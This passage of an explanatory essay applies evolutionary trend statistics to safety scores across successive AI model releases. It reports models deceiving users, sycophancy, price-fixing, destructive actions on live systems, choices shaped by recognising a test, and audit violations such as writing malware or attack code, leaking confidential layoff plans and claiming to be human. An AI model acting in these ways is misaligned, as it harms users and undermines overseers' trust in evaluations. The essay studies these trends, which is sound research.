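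|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 5.5% | 26.8% | +21 | +8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | under 3% | 19–20% | at least +16 | +10% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 67.5% | 55% | −12.5 | −7% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 34% | 34.5% | about 0 | −5% |

The directions agree for three families, but Qwen is flat on the quoted rates. The count is therefore either two rises and two falls or, if Qwen is treated as a tie, two rises, one fall and one tie.

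The two families whose scores rose both started close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 could have fallen by less than 3 points and GPT-4o by about 5, while the changes in this study were often far larger. The rule for pairs near the floor excludes both, leaving one fall and one pair with no clear direction. The families with room to move both ways don't support the conclusion that newer models are generally easier to misuse, which a reader might draw from the GPT and Claude results alone.

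Still, the rises are probably real, and a plausible cause is that the newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than the older ones. Ford and colleagues point out that a refusal counts as harmless, so a model that refuses nearly everything scores well without being any better at giving safe answers. If a developer trains such a model to refuse less, its harm rate almost has to rise from such a low start.

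The pairs are also imperfect comparisons of one generation with the next. Anthropic released other Sonnet models between 3.5 and 4.5, so that difference is the sum of several steps. Pixtral Large is bigger than Pixtral 12B, so size and generation changed together. Different groups of annotators also rated the two sets of models, with 17 people in the first group and 12 in the second. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between individual raters, and a uniformly stricter second group would have raised the rates in all four families, but the rates did not rise in all four.

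### The count for each behaviour

The table counts the steps that remain after the exclusions, treating the Gemini models in each generation as one. The *p*-values come from two-sided sign tests on these counts, not from the studies.

| Behaviour | Rises | Falls | *p*-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sycophancy (Gemini) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Deception (GPT, Qwen, DeepSeek) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Price-fixing (Claude Opus) | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
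| Harmful answers (Pixtral) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Every row has fewer than six pairs, so none could have reached the 0.05 threshold even if all its steps had gone the same way. An even split in so few pairs is also very weak evidence that change is unbiased. With two rises in four, the 95 per cent interval for the long-run share of successors that score higher runs from about 7 to 93 per cent, which is compatible with a strong bias in either direction or no bias. The counts do rule out the simplest form of driven trend, in which every new release is more sycophantic or more deceptive than the last.

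The rows together give three rises and six falls (*p* = 0.51), but this total has no clear meaning because the behaviours need not rise or fall together. The quality of the evidence also varies, from a measured fall of 46 percentage points at DeepSeek to verbal descriptions of the Opus models.

More pairs may already exist in data collected for other purposes. Anthropic's audits of successive Claude models form a longer series, although pairs within one company's line share many causes. The sycophancy comparison by Conlon and Schwardmann is broader. If each of its 17 companies had a single line of models, its 102 models would supply 85 pairs. Most companies sell several sizes at once, so the real number is lower, but it could still approach the 50 or so needed to detect a driven trend in which 70 per cent of successors score higher. The test would exclude few pairs, because none of the models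 scored near the bottom of the scale. It would need only each model's score and a list of which model replaced which.

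## The subclade test and the replacement of one family by another

The subclade test requires only the scores of a group of models at one moment and the family each model belongs to, whereas the ancestor–descendant test requires knowing which model replaced which. In biology, a clade is a family with a common ancestor, and a subclade is a smaller family inside it. Either a floor or a push can give a group's scores a long upper tail, but if the floor is responsible, families far above it should not have one.

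### Skewness

Skewness measures how lopsided a set of scores is. It is positive when a few scores lie far above the rest, negative when a few lie far below, and zero for a symmetrical set such as a bell curve. Cubing each score's difference from the mean and averaging the cubes gives the third central moment, *M*₃. Cubing keeps the sign of each difference and makes the largest ones count most. Dividing *M*₃ by the cube of the standard deviation gives the skewness.

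If four models deceive users in 0, 0, 0 and 4 per cent of tests, the mean is 1 per cent. The cubed differences from the mean are −1, −1, −1 and 27, which average 6. The standard deviation is 1.73, so the skewness is 6/1.73³, or about 1.15.

The fair walk beside a wall produces a skewness of about 1, because the wall leaves only the upper half of a bell curve. A family of walkers that starts at 40 will almost never reach the wall in 100 steps, so its heights stay symmetrical. The test uses this contrast. The researcher first checks that the whole group is skewed upwards, then picks families whose scores lie well above the group's average and measures the skewness of each. If these families are also skewed upwards, something other than the floor is causing their skew, and the trend is probably driven. If they are symmetrical, the floor is the likelier cause of the group's skew.

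The subclade test can miss a steady push, because such a push moves a family's scores without making their distribution lopsided. A symmetrical family is therefore weaker evidence against a push than it seems. For example, if a score has a 60% chance of rising by a point at each step and otherwise falls by a point, with no wall nearby, the skewness after 100 steps is −0.04. A push that works through occasional jumps does leave a tail. If each release has a 10% chance of raising the score by a point and otherwise leaves it unchanged, a family's scores after 20 releases have a skewness of 0.6, however far the family is from the floor.

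The subclade test can also indicate a driven trend where none exists, if the size of each step is proportional to the score. For example, if a family starts at 8 per cent and each step doubles or halves the rate with equal chance, a typical set of four models will score 2, 8, 8 and 32 per cent after two steps, with a skewness of 1.0. The same scores are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so this test too is safer on the logit scale.

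### Wang's partition

The simple test gives a yes or no for each family. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, split the skew of the whole group into three parts, and applied the method to the sizes of fossil rodents and the muscles of brachiopods, which are shelled sea animals. In symbols, the split is

*M*₃ = Σ *w*(*m* − *M*)³ + Σ *wk* + 3 Σ *w*(*m* − *M*)*v*.

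Here *M* is the mean score of all the models, and Σ means a sum over families. For each family, *w* is its share of the models, *m* its mean score, *v* its variance and *k* its third central moment, calculated about *m*.

The formula is exact. A model's distance from *M* is its distance from its family's mean plus that mean's distance from *M*. Cubing this sum gives four terms, and one of them vanishes because distances from a mean average to zero.

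The first part, skew between families, is large when a few families have much higher means than the rest. The second, skew within families, is large when individual families have long upper tails. The third is large when high-scoring families are more spread out than low-scoring ones. Wang counts skew within families as driven and the other two parts as passive.

In an invented example, three developer families have four models each. The mean of all 12 scores is 6 per cent, and each family's *w* is one third.

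| Family | Scores (%) | *m* | *v* | *k* | Between | Within | Unequal variance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | −41.7 | 2 | −15 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 | −0.3 | 2 | −3 |
| C | 10, 10, 10, 18 | 12 | 12 | 48 | 72 | 16 | 72 |
| Sum | | | | | 30 | 20 | 54 |

The total is 104, which matches *M*₃ calculated directly from the 12 scores. Skew between families accounts for 29 per cent of the total, skew within families for 19 per cent and unequal variance for 52 per cent. On Wang's reading, the trend is therefore four-fifths passive.

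The simple test would give the opposite result, because family C, the only one above the group's average, has a skewness of 1.15, higher than the group's 0.76. The other two families have the same skewness as C. The share within families is small only because the differences between families add so much to the total. If B and C had the same means and variances but were symmetrical, the total would still be 86, of which only 2 would come from within families. A researcher should therefore report each family's skewness beside the three shares.

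The shares also depend on how the researcher groups the models into families. All of the skew is within families if the 12 models count as one family, and all of it is between families if each model counts as its own. A figure such as 19 per cent is therefore meaningful only for a stated grouping, which the researcher should fix before seeing the scores.

In *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023) applied the partition to the backbones of 1,136 living mammal species in ten groups. Their indices of complexity are higher when each region of the back has more vertebrae and when the regions have more equal numbers of them. Skew within groups made up 25 to 32 per cent of the total skew, depending on the index, and unequal variance made up the largest part. They concluded that the trend was mainly passive, with a driven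 component.

Their comparison of ancestors with descendants gave stronger evidence of a push. Increases in the indices significantly outnumbered decreases, and the average increase was much larger than the average decrease. Li and colleagues list several reasons the share within groups can be low despite a push. For example, some groups may be skewed in opposite directions, and a few large groups can hide the pattern in small ones.

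A more basic reason is that skew and trend are different quantities. The loaded coin produces a rise that is almost entirely driven, with almost no skew. So finding 30 per cent of the skew within families does not mean that a push caused 30 per cent of the rise.

### A different answer at each level

Gregory's diagrams show that a trend can be driven across a whole group but passive in every lineage, or the reverse. Both patterns can easily arise among AI models.

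In a hypothetical example of the first, a developer's four successive base models each deceive users 3 percentage points more often than the one before. Other companies make 40 fine-tunes of each base model, which are equally likely to deceive more or less often than their parent. All three steps between base models are rises, while the 160 steps from base model to fine-tune are 80 rises and 80 falls. Someone who pooled the steps would count 83 rises and 80 falls and find no bias, although deception is increasing across the whole field.

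In one of the simulations in McShea (1996), *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, a strong bias acts only occasionally, at the transitions between groups. McShea classifies such a case as driven at the largest scale, because a bias causes the trend across groups, whatever happens inside each group.

In the reverse case, suppose four families start at 4 per cent. Two rise by 2 points with every release, and two fall by 2 points until they reach zero. After five releases they are at 14, 14, 0 and 0, so the mean has risen from 4 to 7 while the minimum has fallen to zero. The minimum test would miss these opposing pushes, but counting rises and falls separately for each family would reveal them.

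Local floors complicate the subclade test further. A company might refuse to release any model that users find too disagreeable, which would set a lower limit on sycophancy in its family, well above the lowest score in the industry. Its models would then cluster near that limit, with a tail above it. Wang's partition would count this as skew within a family, and therefore as driven, although a floor caused it.

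### When a family disappears

Sorting changes the partition as well as the average. If family A in the table is discontinued, the mean of the remaining models rises from 6 to 8.5 per cent. Skew between the two remaining families is zero, and the share within families rises from 19 to 36 per cent. The trend looks more driven, although the only change is the loss of the best-behaved family.

The minimum test is no help here, because it assumes growing diversity, as McShea points out.

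A rise of this kind is not "driven" in McShea's sense, because the changes within lineages are not biased. Wagner (1996), in *Contrasting the Underlying Patterns of Active Trends in Morphologic Evolution*, uses "active" for any trend in which some forms replace others, including trends produced by sorting. Elsewhere, Wagner describes a driven trend as one possible explanation of an active one.

In Wagner's example, three features became more common among snails and their relatives between about 490 and 420 million years ago: tall spires, slanted shell openings and a narrow notch in the edge of the opening. All three trends were active, but they had different causes.

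- **Narrow notches.** Daughter species tended to have narrower notches than their ancestors, which is a driven trend in McShea's sense. Species with wide notches were also less likely to survive the mass extinction at the end of the Ordovician period.
- **Tall spires.** Wagner found no general bias from ancestor to daughter. Species with the lowest values for this trait were less likely to survive an earlier wave of extinctions, and species with high values tended to have daughters like themselves.
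- **Slanted openings.** Simulations showed that the shape of the family tree could have produced this trend by itself. Some branches happened to prosper, and the trait went with them.

Wagner calls the last case species hitchhiking. The trait's spread is not evidence that it was useful, because the family carrying it may have succeeded for an unrelated reason or by luck. Luck matters more when there are few families. *Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that most animal groups contain few species at any one time, so chance alone can change their make-up. The AI industry has few large developers, so one company's exit could shift an average in the same way.

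### Retirements and market share

Sorting among AI models can happen in two ways. A developer can abandon a line or leave the market, which changes the average behaviour of the available models. Users can also move from one developer to another, which changes the average behaviour they encounter even if the available models stay the same. When a developer replaces an old version with its successor, the average changes by the difference between the two, so this counts as change within a lineage rather than sorting.

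With usage figures, a researcher can separate the two sources of change exactly:

change in the average = Σ (*s*′ − *s*)*m* + Σ *s*′(*m*′ − *m*).

Here *s* and *m* are a family's share of use and mean score before, and *s*′ and *m*′ are the same quantities after. The first sum measures sorting, and the second measures change within families. This is a simple form of the Price equation, which biologists have extended to separate sorting at several levels, according to *Approaches to Macroevolution*.

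Suppose the three families, A, B and C, with mean deception rates of 1, 5 and 12 per cent, start with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of all use. Later their shares are 20, 30 and 50 per cent, and each family's deception rate has fallen by 1 percentage point. The average rate that users meet rises from 4.4 to 6.7 per cent, because sorting adds 3.3 points and change within families subtracts 1. An ancestor–descendant test would correctly find that deception fell in all three pairs, but users would still meet more of it than before.

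The calculation measures how much sorting took place, but not what caused it. Users may have preferred C's behaviour, in which case the market is selecting for it, or C may have been cheaper, in which case deception spread as a side effect of its lower price.

A simple check for chance is to reshuffle the changes in share among the families, much as Wagner used simulations to see what a family tree could produce without selection. Three changes in share (−30, 0 and +30 points) can be assigned to three families in six ways, and the example's arrangement gives the largest rise. Chance would produce it one time in six, so three families are too few to show that sorting favoured deception. With five families there are 120 arrangements, which is enough for a clear result if the pattern is strong.

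### All three tests on 91 genomes

The minimum, ancestor–descendant and subclade tests can disagree. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* (2020) applied all three to the same data, the genomes of 91 kinds of photosynthetic bacteria, using six measures of complexity. The main measure, SCC, comes from an algorithm that cuts a genome into stretches with different mixtures of the four DNA letters. It is higher when there are more stretches and when they differ more. Two variants, SCC-RY and SCC-KM, first merge the four letters into two pairs. Another measure, the genomic signature, compares how often short DNA sequences occur in a genome with how often they would occur in a random one.

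For the minimum test, the researchers estimated each measure's value at the earliest branch of the family tree and compared it with the values at 179 other points, both living bacteria and reconstructed ancestors. For the ancestor–descendant test, they counted rises and falls in the upper part of the range.

| Measure | Points above the earliest branch | Rises | Falls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SCC | 78% | 36 | 2 |
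| SCC-RY | 73% | 15 | 5 |
| SCC-KM | about 77% | 15 | 15 |
| Genomic signature | 17% | 33 | 5 |

SCC passed both tests. SCC-KM passed the minimum test, but its steps were split evenly between increases and decreases, and a separate regression showed no overall trend. The genomic signature failed the minimum test because most of the tree was below the starting value, but nearly all of its counted steps were increases.

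The subclade test gave no result because none of the 36 combinations of family and trait qualified. The researchers chose four families of 8 to 22 species and nine traits (the six measures plus genome size, number of genes and the share of two of the DNA letters). A family qualifies only if it lies reliably above the whole group. In 16 combinations the family's median was below the group's, and in the other 20 it was not significantly higher. SCC would have been a poor candidate anyway, because its distribution across the 91 genomes was not significantly skewed. The researchers instead looked for changes over time inside the four families, and found rising trends in SCC, SCC-RY and the genomic signature.

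They concluded that the rise in complexity was driven, probably by natural selection, though they did not test for selection directly. Two features of the method favour rises and may have inflated the count of 36 to 2. The researchers kept only pairs in which both ancestor and descendant were above average, which removes some falls but not the matching rises. They also estimated the ancestors from living genomes, using weighted averages. An average is less extreme than the highest values that go into it, so descendants near the top of the range will tend to exceed their estimated ancestors even if nothing is driving complexity upward. The even split for SCC-KM shows that the method does not always produce an excess of rises, but it does not show how large the bias was for SCC.

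The choice of statistical test also affected the result. The study gives a *p*-value of 0.19 for the 15 rises and 5 falls of SCC-RY, and so counts this measure as failing the ancestor–descendant test. Fisher's exact test gives that value if the 15–5 split is compared with a second sample of 20 that split evenly. But there is no second sample, only the even split expected if change is unbiased, and a sign test against that expectation gives 0.04.

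### What to do when the tests disagree

The results for SCC-KM make sense if the measure rose once, early, and then wandered. Most of the tree would inherit that rise and lie above the starting point, while later steps would go up and down equally often. The minimum test would then count that single rise many times, because relatives are not independent.

The genomic signature could reflect an early fall followed by a rise in part of the tree, or the bias in how the researchers selected pairs. One could tell these apart by counting steps separately for early and late branches and selecting pairs on the ancestor's value alone.

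In general, when results conflict, a researcher should first check that the tests cover the same models, period and part of the range. If they do, the count of steps best predicts what the next release will do, because it measures the bias directly. The minimum test shows how far the bottom of the group has moved since the start, and the subclade test shows whether the upper tail needs an explanation other than the floor. A weak result from either test should not outweigh a clear count from a good set of pairs.

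AI researchers have one advantage over biologists because they can often test the ancestor itself instead of reconstructing it from its descendants.

### The data an AI version would need

The subclade test needs large families, because skewness is hard to estimate. In a sample of *n* scores from a bell curve, its standard error is

√(6(*n* − 2) / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 3))).

The standard error of skewness is 0.58 for 10 models and 0.30 for 60. A family with a true skewness of 0.6, as in the example of occasional jumps, would need about 60 members to distinguish a result of that size from chance. Conlon and Schwardmann's 102 models average six per company, and the skewness of six scores has to be beyond about 1.2 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. Averaging over eight such companies would lower the threshold to about 0.4. But their measure of sycophancy has a neutral point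 in the middle and no floor nearby, so there is little for this test to explain. Deception and power-seeking do have a floor, but the studies of them described so far cover at most 24 models.

Each model also needs many trials, because chance errors near the floor are skewed. If every model in a family deceives in exactly 2 per cent of cases and a researcher tests each one 50 times, chance alone will give the measured rates a skewness of about 1. With 1,000 trials each, the skewness falls to about 0.2. If the models deceive in 20 per cent of cases, the measured rates have a skewness of about 0.2 with only 50 trials each, which is another reason to choose families far from the floor.

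Open models on Hugging Face could supply families of the right size. The tree that starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members. If they were independent, that would be enough to detect a skewness of about 0.4, but shared ancestry raises the threshold. A researcher could use the models' weights to check the family labels and remove near-duplicates, then run the same deception test on several trees of this size. At least some of the trees would have to start from base models that already deceive fairly often. The sorting calculation would also require download or usage figures for each family at two dates.

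## Fitting models of change to a series of releases

The minimum, ancestor–descendant and subclade tests each look for one sign of a driven trend. A later approach uses every score in a series. The researcher writes down several models of how a trait could change, calculates how probable the observed scores would be under each, and prefers the model that best explains the scores relative to its complexity. *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (Hunt, 2006) set out this approach for successive fossils of one lineage. It also applies directly to successive releases in one line of AI models.

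### Four models of change

In the table, *x*ₜ is the score of release *t*, *b* is the bias per step, and *e*ₜ is a random amount that averages zero.

| Model of change | Equation | Quantities to estimate | Best forecast for the next release |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Unbiased walk | *x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *e*ₜ | 2 | The latest score |
| Biased walk | *x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *b* + *e*ₜ | 3 | The latest score plus *b* |
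| Stasis | *x*ₜ = θ + *e*ₜ | 2 | θ |
| Sudden shift | *x*ₜ = θ₁ + *e*ₜ, then θ₂ + *e*ₜ | 4 | θ₂ |

In the two random walks, each release starts from the previous release's score, so a random change carries over to every later release. In stasis, scores vary independently around a fixed level θ, so an unusually high score doesn't help predict the next one. A sudden shift is stasis around one level followed by stasis around another.

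None of the four models has a lower bound, so they suit lines whose scores stay well above zero or are on the logit scale. A passive trend would appear as an unbiased walk in most such lines, and a driven trend as a biased walk where *b* has the same sign in most lines.

### Likelihood and AICc

The likelihood of a model of change is the probability of the observed scores if that model is true. Hunt and Carrano (2010), in their *Supplemental Material*, give the log-likelihood of a single observed change Δ as

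ln *L* = −½ ln(2π*V*) − (Δ − *M*)² / (2*V*),

where *M* is the change that the model predicts and *V* is its variance. Over *t* steps, an unbiased walk predicts *M* = 0 and a biased walk predicts *M* = *tb*. In both, *V* is *t*σ², where σ is the standard deviation of a single step, plus the variance due to measurement error. Suppose σ is 2 points and a score rises by 3 in one step. The log-likelihood is −1.74 if *b* is 2 and −2.74 if *b* is zero, so the rise is about 2.7 times as probable under the biased walk. Adding up the log-likelihoods of all the steps gives the figure for the series.

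A biased walk always fits at least as well as an unbiased one, because it can set *b* to zero. Researchers therefore add a penalty for each extra quantity. The usual measure is AICc, the Akaike information criterion corrected for small samples:

AICc = 2*K* − 2 ln *L* + 2*K*(*K* + 1) / (*n* − *K* − 1).

*K* is the number of quantities to estimate, *n* is the number of scores, and the lowest AICc is best. The correction is severe in short series, as the total penalties show:

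| Releases | Unbiased walk or stasis | Biased walk | Sudden shift |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 16 | undefined | undefined |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | undefined |
| 6 | 8 | 18 | 48 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 10 | 16 |
| 21 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 10.5 |

AICc can assess a biased walk only if a line has at least five releases, and a sudden shift only if it has at least six. With six releases, the penalty for a biased walk is 10 points higher than for an unbiased one. If the releases' scores have no measurement error, the biased walk fits well enough to offset this only when the average step is more than 2.5 times the standard deviation of the steps. With 21 releases, 0.4 times is enough.

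The result also depends on which models of change the researcher includes. *Trait Evolution*, a tutorial on Hunt's software, compares nine models on a series of 21 samples. A researcher who compared only the three simplest would lean towards a driven trend, because the biased walk has the best AICc, at 73.1 against 74.3 for the unbiased walk and 76.1 for stasis. But the sudden shift scores 61.8, which makes it almost 300 times as well supported as the biased walk. An unbiased walk that turns into stasis scores 61.6, too close to the sudden shift to tell which of these two leading models is better.

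The same thing has happened with real fossils. Palaeontologists had long cited the single-celled sea organism *Globorotalia* as a case of "punctuated gradualism", or gradual change between two stable periods. *Gradual or pulsed evolution* (Hunt, 2008) compared explicit models. The best one also had two stable periods, but the change between them was faster than usual and had no built-in direction.

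Models of directional change rarely fit best in such comparisons. Hunt fitted stasis, an unbiased walk and a biased walk to 251 trait series from 53 fossil lineages, and the biased walk was the best fit for 5 per cent of the series. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, report that more sensitive methods raise the figure to 13 per cent. They add that the sample probably contains too many directional cases, because researchers prefer to study lineages that already look gradual. These figures are a poor guide to AI models, though. The biased walk fits best only when directional pressure is strong or long-lasting, so a low percentage does not mean that such pressure is rare.

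### The middle of the series adds nothing to the estimated bias

The natural estimate of the bias per step is the average of the observed steps. When these are added up, every score except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + (*x*₂ − *x*₁) + … + (*x*ₙ − *x*ₙ₋₁) = *x*ₙ − *x*₀.

The estimate is therefore (*x*ₙ − *x*₀)/*n*, the last score minus the first, divided by the number of steps. The series 2, 4, 7, 9, 12 and 2, 9, 1, 8, 12 both give a bias of 2.5 points per step. The scores in between affect only the precision of the estimate. In the first series the steps are 2, 3, 2 and 3, so the standard error is 0.3. In the second they are 7, −8, 7 and 4, so the standard error is 3.6, which is larger than the estimate itself.

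The standard error is σ/√*n*. To detect a bias at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, the bias has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero, which gives

*n* = (2.8σ/*b*)².

A bias of half a standard deviation takes about 32 steps to detect. At one release every three months, 32 steps would take eight years, and no AI product line has had so many releases. A bias of a full standard deviation takes about 8 steps, and a quarter of one takes about 126. The true numbers are slightly higher, because the researcher also has to estimate the standard deviation from the same steps. A sign test, which only counts rises and falls, needs about 50 steps to detect a bias of half a standard deviation.

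Scoring more versions from the same period doesn't make the bias easier to detect; only a longer period does. With ten checkpoints per release, for example, there are ten times as many steps, but each has a tenth of the bias and a tenth of the variance. The ratio *b*/σ therefore falls by a factor of √10, and the number of steps required also rises tenfold.

The second is to test each release more thoroughly. If σ is 3 points and each score has a measurement error of 2, the standard error of the bias after nine steps is 1.05. Perfect measurement would lower it only to 1.00, because most of the uncertainty comes from how much the releases really differ, which more test questions do not reduce.

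Measurement error matters when it is large compared with the steps. In *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, Ergon (2026) simulated biased walks and took ten samples from each. When the error in each sample was about as large as the random change between neighbouring samples, 397 of 1,000 runs gave a negative estimate of the step variance, although a variance cannot be negative. The usual response is to set the variance to zero, which turns the walk into a straight line with measurement error around it. All four of Ergon's real data sets also gave negative estimates, and in two of them Hunt's method gave slopes 21 and 41 per cent lower than a weighted regression did.

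With errors that large, the middle scores do help, because they average out the error at the two ends. Ergon recommends generalised least squares, a form of regression that allows for both the walk and the error. Hunt and Carrano's second way of building the likelihood, which treats all the scores jointly, gives the same slope once the step variance is known. AI researchers have an easier problem than palaeontologists, since they can reduce measurement error by running more trials. But they should not rely on the *p*-value of an ordinary trend line fitted to a series of releases. Such a line assumes that σ is zero, and unbiased walks often produce a "significant" slope on that assumption.

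### Excursion tests

An excursion test checks whether a series has moved further from its starting point than chance would take it. Mix (2022), in *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, divides chance into sampling error, where scores differ only because each measurement is imperfect, and random change in the trait itself. A change too large for sampling error alone to explain is a "minimal trend", a real difference between then and now. A change too large for both together to explain is a "directed trend", which is evidence of a consistent push.

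To run the test, the researcher divides the largest distance the score reaches from its starting value by σ√*n*. In a long unbiased walk, this ratio lies between about 0.56 and 2.50 in 95 per cent of cases. A ratio above this range suggests a push in one direction, while a ratio below it suggests stasis, in which something keeps returning the score to its old level.

Suppose a line of models has taken 16 steps with a typical size of 2 points, so σ√*n* is 8. The maximum distance an unbiased walk reaches from its starting point would then usually be between 4.5 and 20 points. If the latest release is 12 points above the first and the measurement error is 1 point, the line has a minimal trend, because the rise is far too large to be explained by sampling error. It does not have a directed trend, because unbiased walks often go that far.

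Short series are again the problem, because even a perfectly steady rise cannot pass the test with fewer than seven steps. If every step is the same size and in the same direction, the ratio is √*n*, where *n* is the number of steps, and this first exceeds 2.50 when *n* is seven.

Mix also warns against treating the size of a directed trend as the strength of selection for the trait. The size measures the strength of the evidence for a push. That push may act on something else that changes along with the trait, as with the snail features that spread because the families that had them prospered.

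### Stepwise change in the mammalian backbone

Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019) show in *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity of the mammalian vertebral column* how much the choice of candidate models can matter. They measured the backbones of 35 living mammals and 15 extinct relatives from before mammals arose. They defined complexity as how much the vertebrae differ from one another, and organisation as how far the vertebrae form smooth sequences and distinct regions. Both increased over time.

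Five of their seven models include a pull towards a preferred level:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + α(θ − *x*ₜ) + *e*ₜ.

The number α is the share of the remaining distance to θ that the trait covers in one step. If α is 0, this is an unbiased walk, and if it is 1, it is stasis. The researchers fitted all seven models to 60 versions of the family tree, because the dates of the fossils are uncertain. These are the median AICc values:

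| Model of change | Complexity | Organisation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull, with θ changing at cynodonts and again at Boreoeutheria | −105.6 | −56.5 |
| Pull towards one level from a different start | −100.0 | −39.4 |
| Pull, with θ changing where new regions of the spine arose | −99.8 | −37.2 |
| Pull, with θ changing at the first mammals | −93.4 | −41.5 |
| Pull before mammals, unbiased walk after | −81.8 | −41.5 |
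| Unbiased walk | −25.5 | 20.5 |
| Biased walk | −20.7 | 26.0 |

Cynodonts are the group containing mammals and their closest extinct relatives, and Boreoeutheria is the branch of mammals that includes primates, rodents and hoofed animals. The model with a change in θ at the origin of each group fitted both traits best. The biased walk fitted worst, even though both traits had risen. Simulations that allowed for the small sample of species also favoured the two-shift model over every alternative.

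The evidence against the two simple walks is very strong, with gaps of about 80 AICc points, but the evidence for these two particular shifts is weaker. For complexity, the runner-up model is only 5.6 points behind, and only two of the six individual measures rose significantly at the second shift. Jones and colleagues also took the positions of the shifts from earlier work on how strongly the regions of the spine differ, a trait closely related to complexity. AICc includes no penalty for choosing the positions this way.

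A new training method could produce the same pattern in AI models. Suppose a developer begins to train on users' ratings of answers, and this moves the preferred level of sycophancy from 10 to 20 per cent. If each release covers half the remaining distance, the next three releases rise by 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points on average. Each scores higher than its predecessor, as in a driven trend, but the expected rise halves each time. A biased walk fitted to those three steps would forecast a further rise of 2.9 points for the next release, whereas the true expected rise is 0.6. If other developers adopted the method at the same time, their lines would rise together and then level off too.

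Whether a change counts as a shift or a push depends partly on how closely one looks. Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022), in *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, studied body size in 2,859 mammal species. They found directional change on 417 branches, typically a fivefold or greater difference in size, and could describe these changes as short biased walks of ordinary small steps. A general push towards larger size across the whole tree, of only 1.3 per cent per million years, added very little to the fit. Similarly, a jump between two AI releases may have built up gradually during training, and checkpoints could show whether it did.

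### Claude in Anthropic's own audits

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major Claude model, which reports the tests it ran. The cards include an automated audit similar to those run with Petri. The audit's scenarios and judge can change between cards, so only scores from the same card are comparable.

*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, scores that model at about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The comparisons for later models come from Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

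| Model and card | Better than | About level with | Slightly worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 and other earlier models | | |
| Mythos 5 | All other earlier models | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 | | |
| Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 | | Opus 5 |

In order of release, the scores alternately improve and decline. Comparing each model with the one it replaced gives a different result. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5, which belongs to another line, but better than Mythos 5, its predecessor. Of the three direct successions in the table, two were improvements (Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1) and one was a slight decline (Mythos Preview to Mythos 5).

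One decline in three steps is weak evidence against a push towards better behaviour. Ben-Dor and Barkai note that a weak but persistent bias looks like noise over short spans and like a trend over long ones. If the bias is half the standard deviation of a single step, 31 per cent of single steps are declines, as are 16 per cent of changes over four steps and 2 per cent over 16. Three steps would include at least one decline about two-thirds of the time.

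Successive models can also improve in an overall ranking while getting worse on a particular measure. On MASK, which pressures models to contradict what they believe, Opus 5 stayed honest in 95 per cent of cases, Mythos 5 in 91 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 85 per cent, even though the overall audit score improved over the same succession.

Rankings give no step sizes, so no one can fit a random walk to them. The Mythos Preview card does have a short numerical series on destructive actions, such as damaging a live computer system while working on a task. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of those tests, the failure rate was 25.0 per cent for Opus 4.5, 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. On the logit scale, the two steps are −1.3 and −2.4, with an average of −1.9. Even a fall this steep gives a *p*-value of 0.18 against an unbiased random walk, because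 there are only two steps. The second step also compares models from different lines, Opus and Mythos.

The size of the second step also depends on the test. In a harder test, the models continued existing coding sessions. Opus 4.6 acted destructively in 40 to 48 per cent of these and Mythos Preview in 18 to 25 per cent. The rate roughly halved, whereas in the first test it fell by a factor of ten.

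Evaluation awareness also complicates the use of later cards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that recognising a test had shaped a choice in 32 per cent of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35 for Mythos 5.1, 36 for Opus 5.5 and 43 for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the models behave better or worse.

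### An independent audit against Anthropic's constitution

Researchers outside Anthropic tested several Claude models against the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. They divided the constitution into 205 testable rules. For each rule, Claude Opus 4.5 ran Petri conversations of up to 30 turns, designed to make the tested model break the rule. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions and flagged worrying transcripts. Several copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 then read each flagged transcript alongside the constitution and decided whether the violation was real, with a second round for borderline cases. The researchers also checked some transcripts themselves.

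| Model | Violations | Worst severity (of 10) | Worst violation |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | 10 | Wrote a complete set of malware |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 3.9% or 7.3% | 9 | Wrote attack code for industrial control systems |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 8 | Sent confidential layoff plans to three executives |
| Opus 4.5 | 3.4% | 8 | Wrote attack code for industrial control systems |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 8 | Insisted that it was a human employee |

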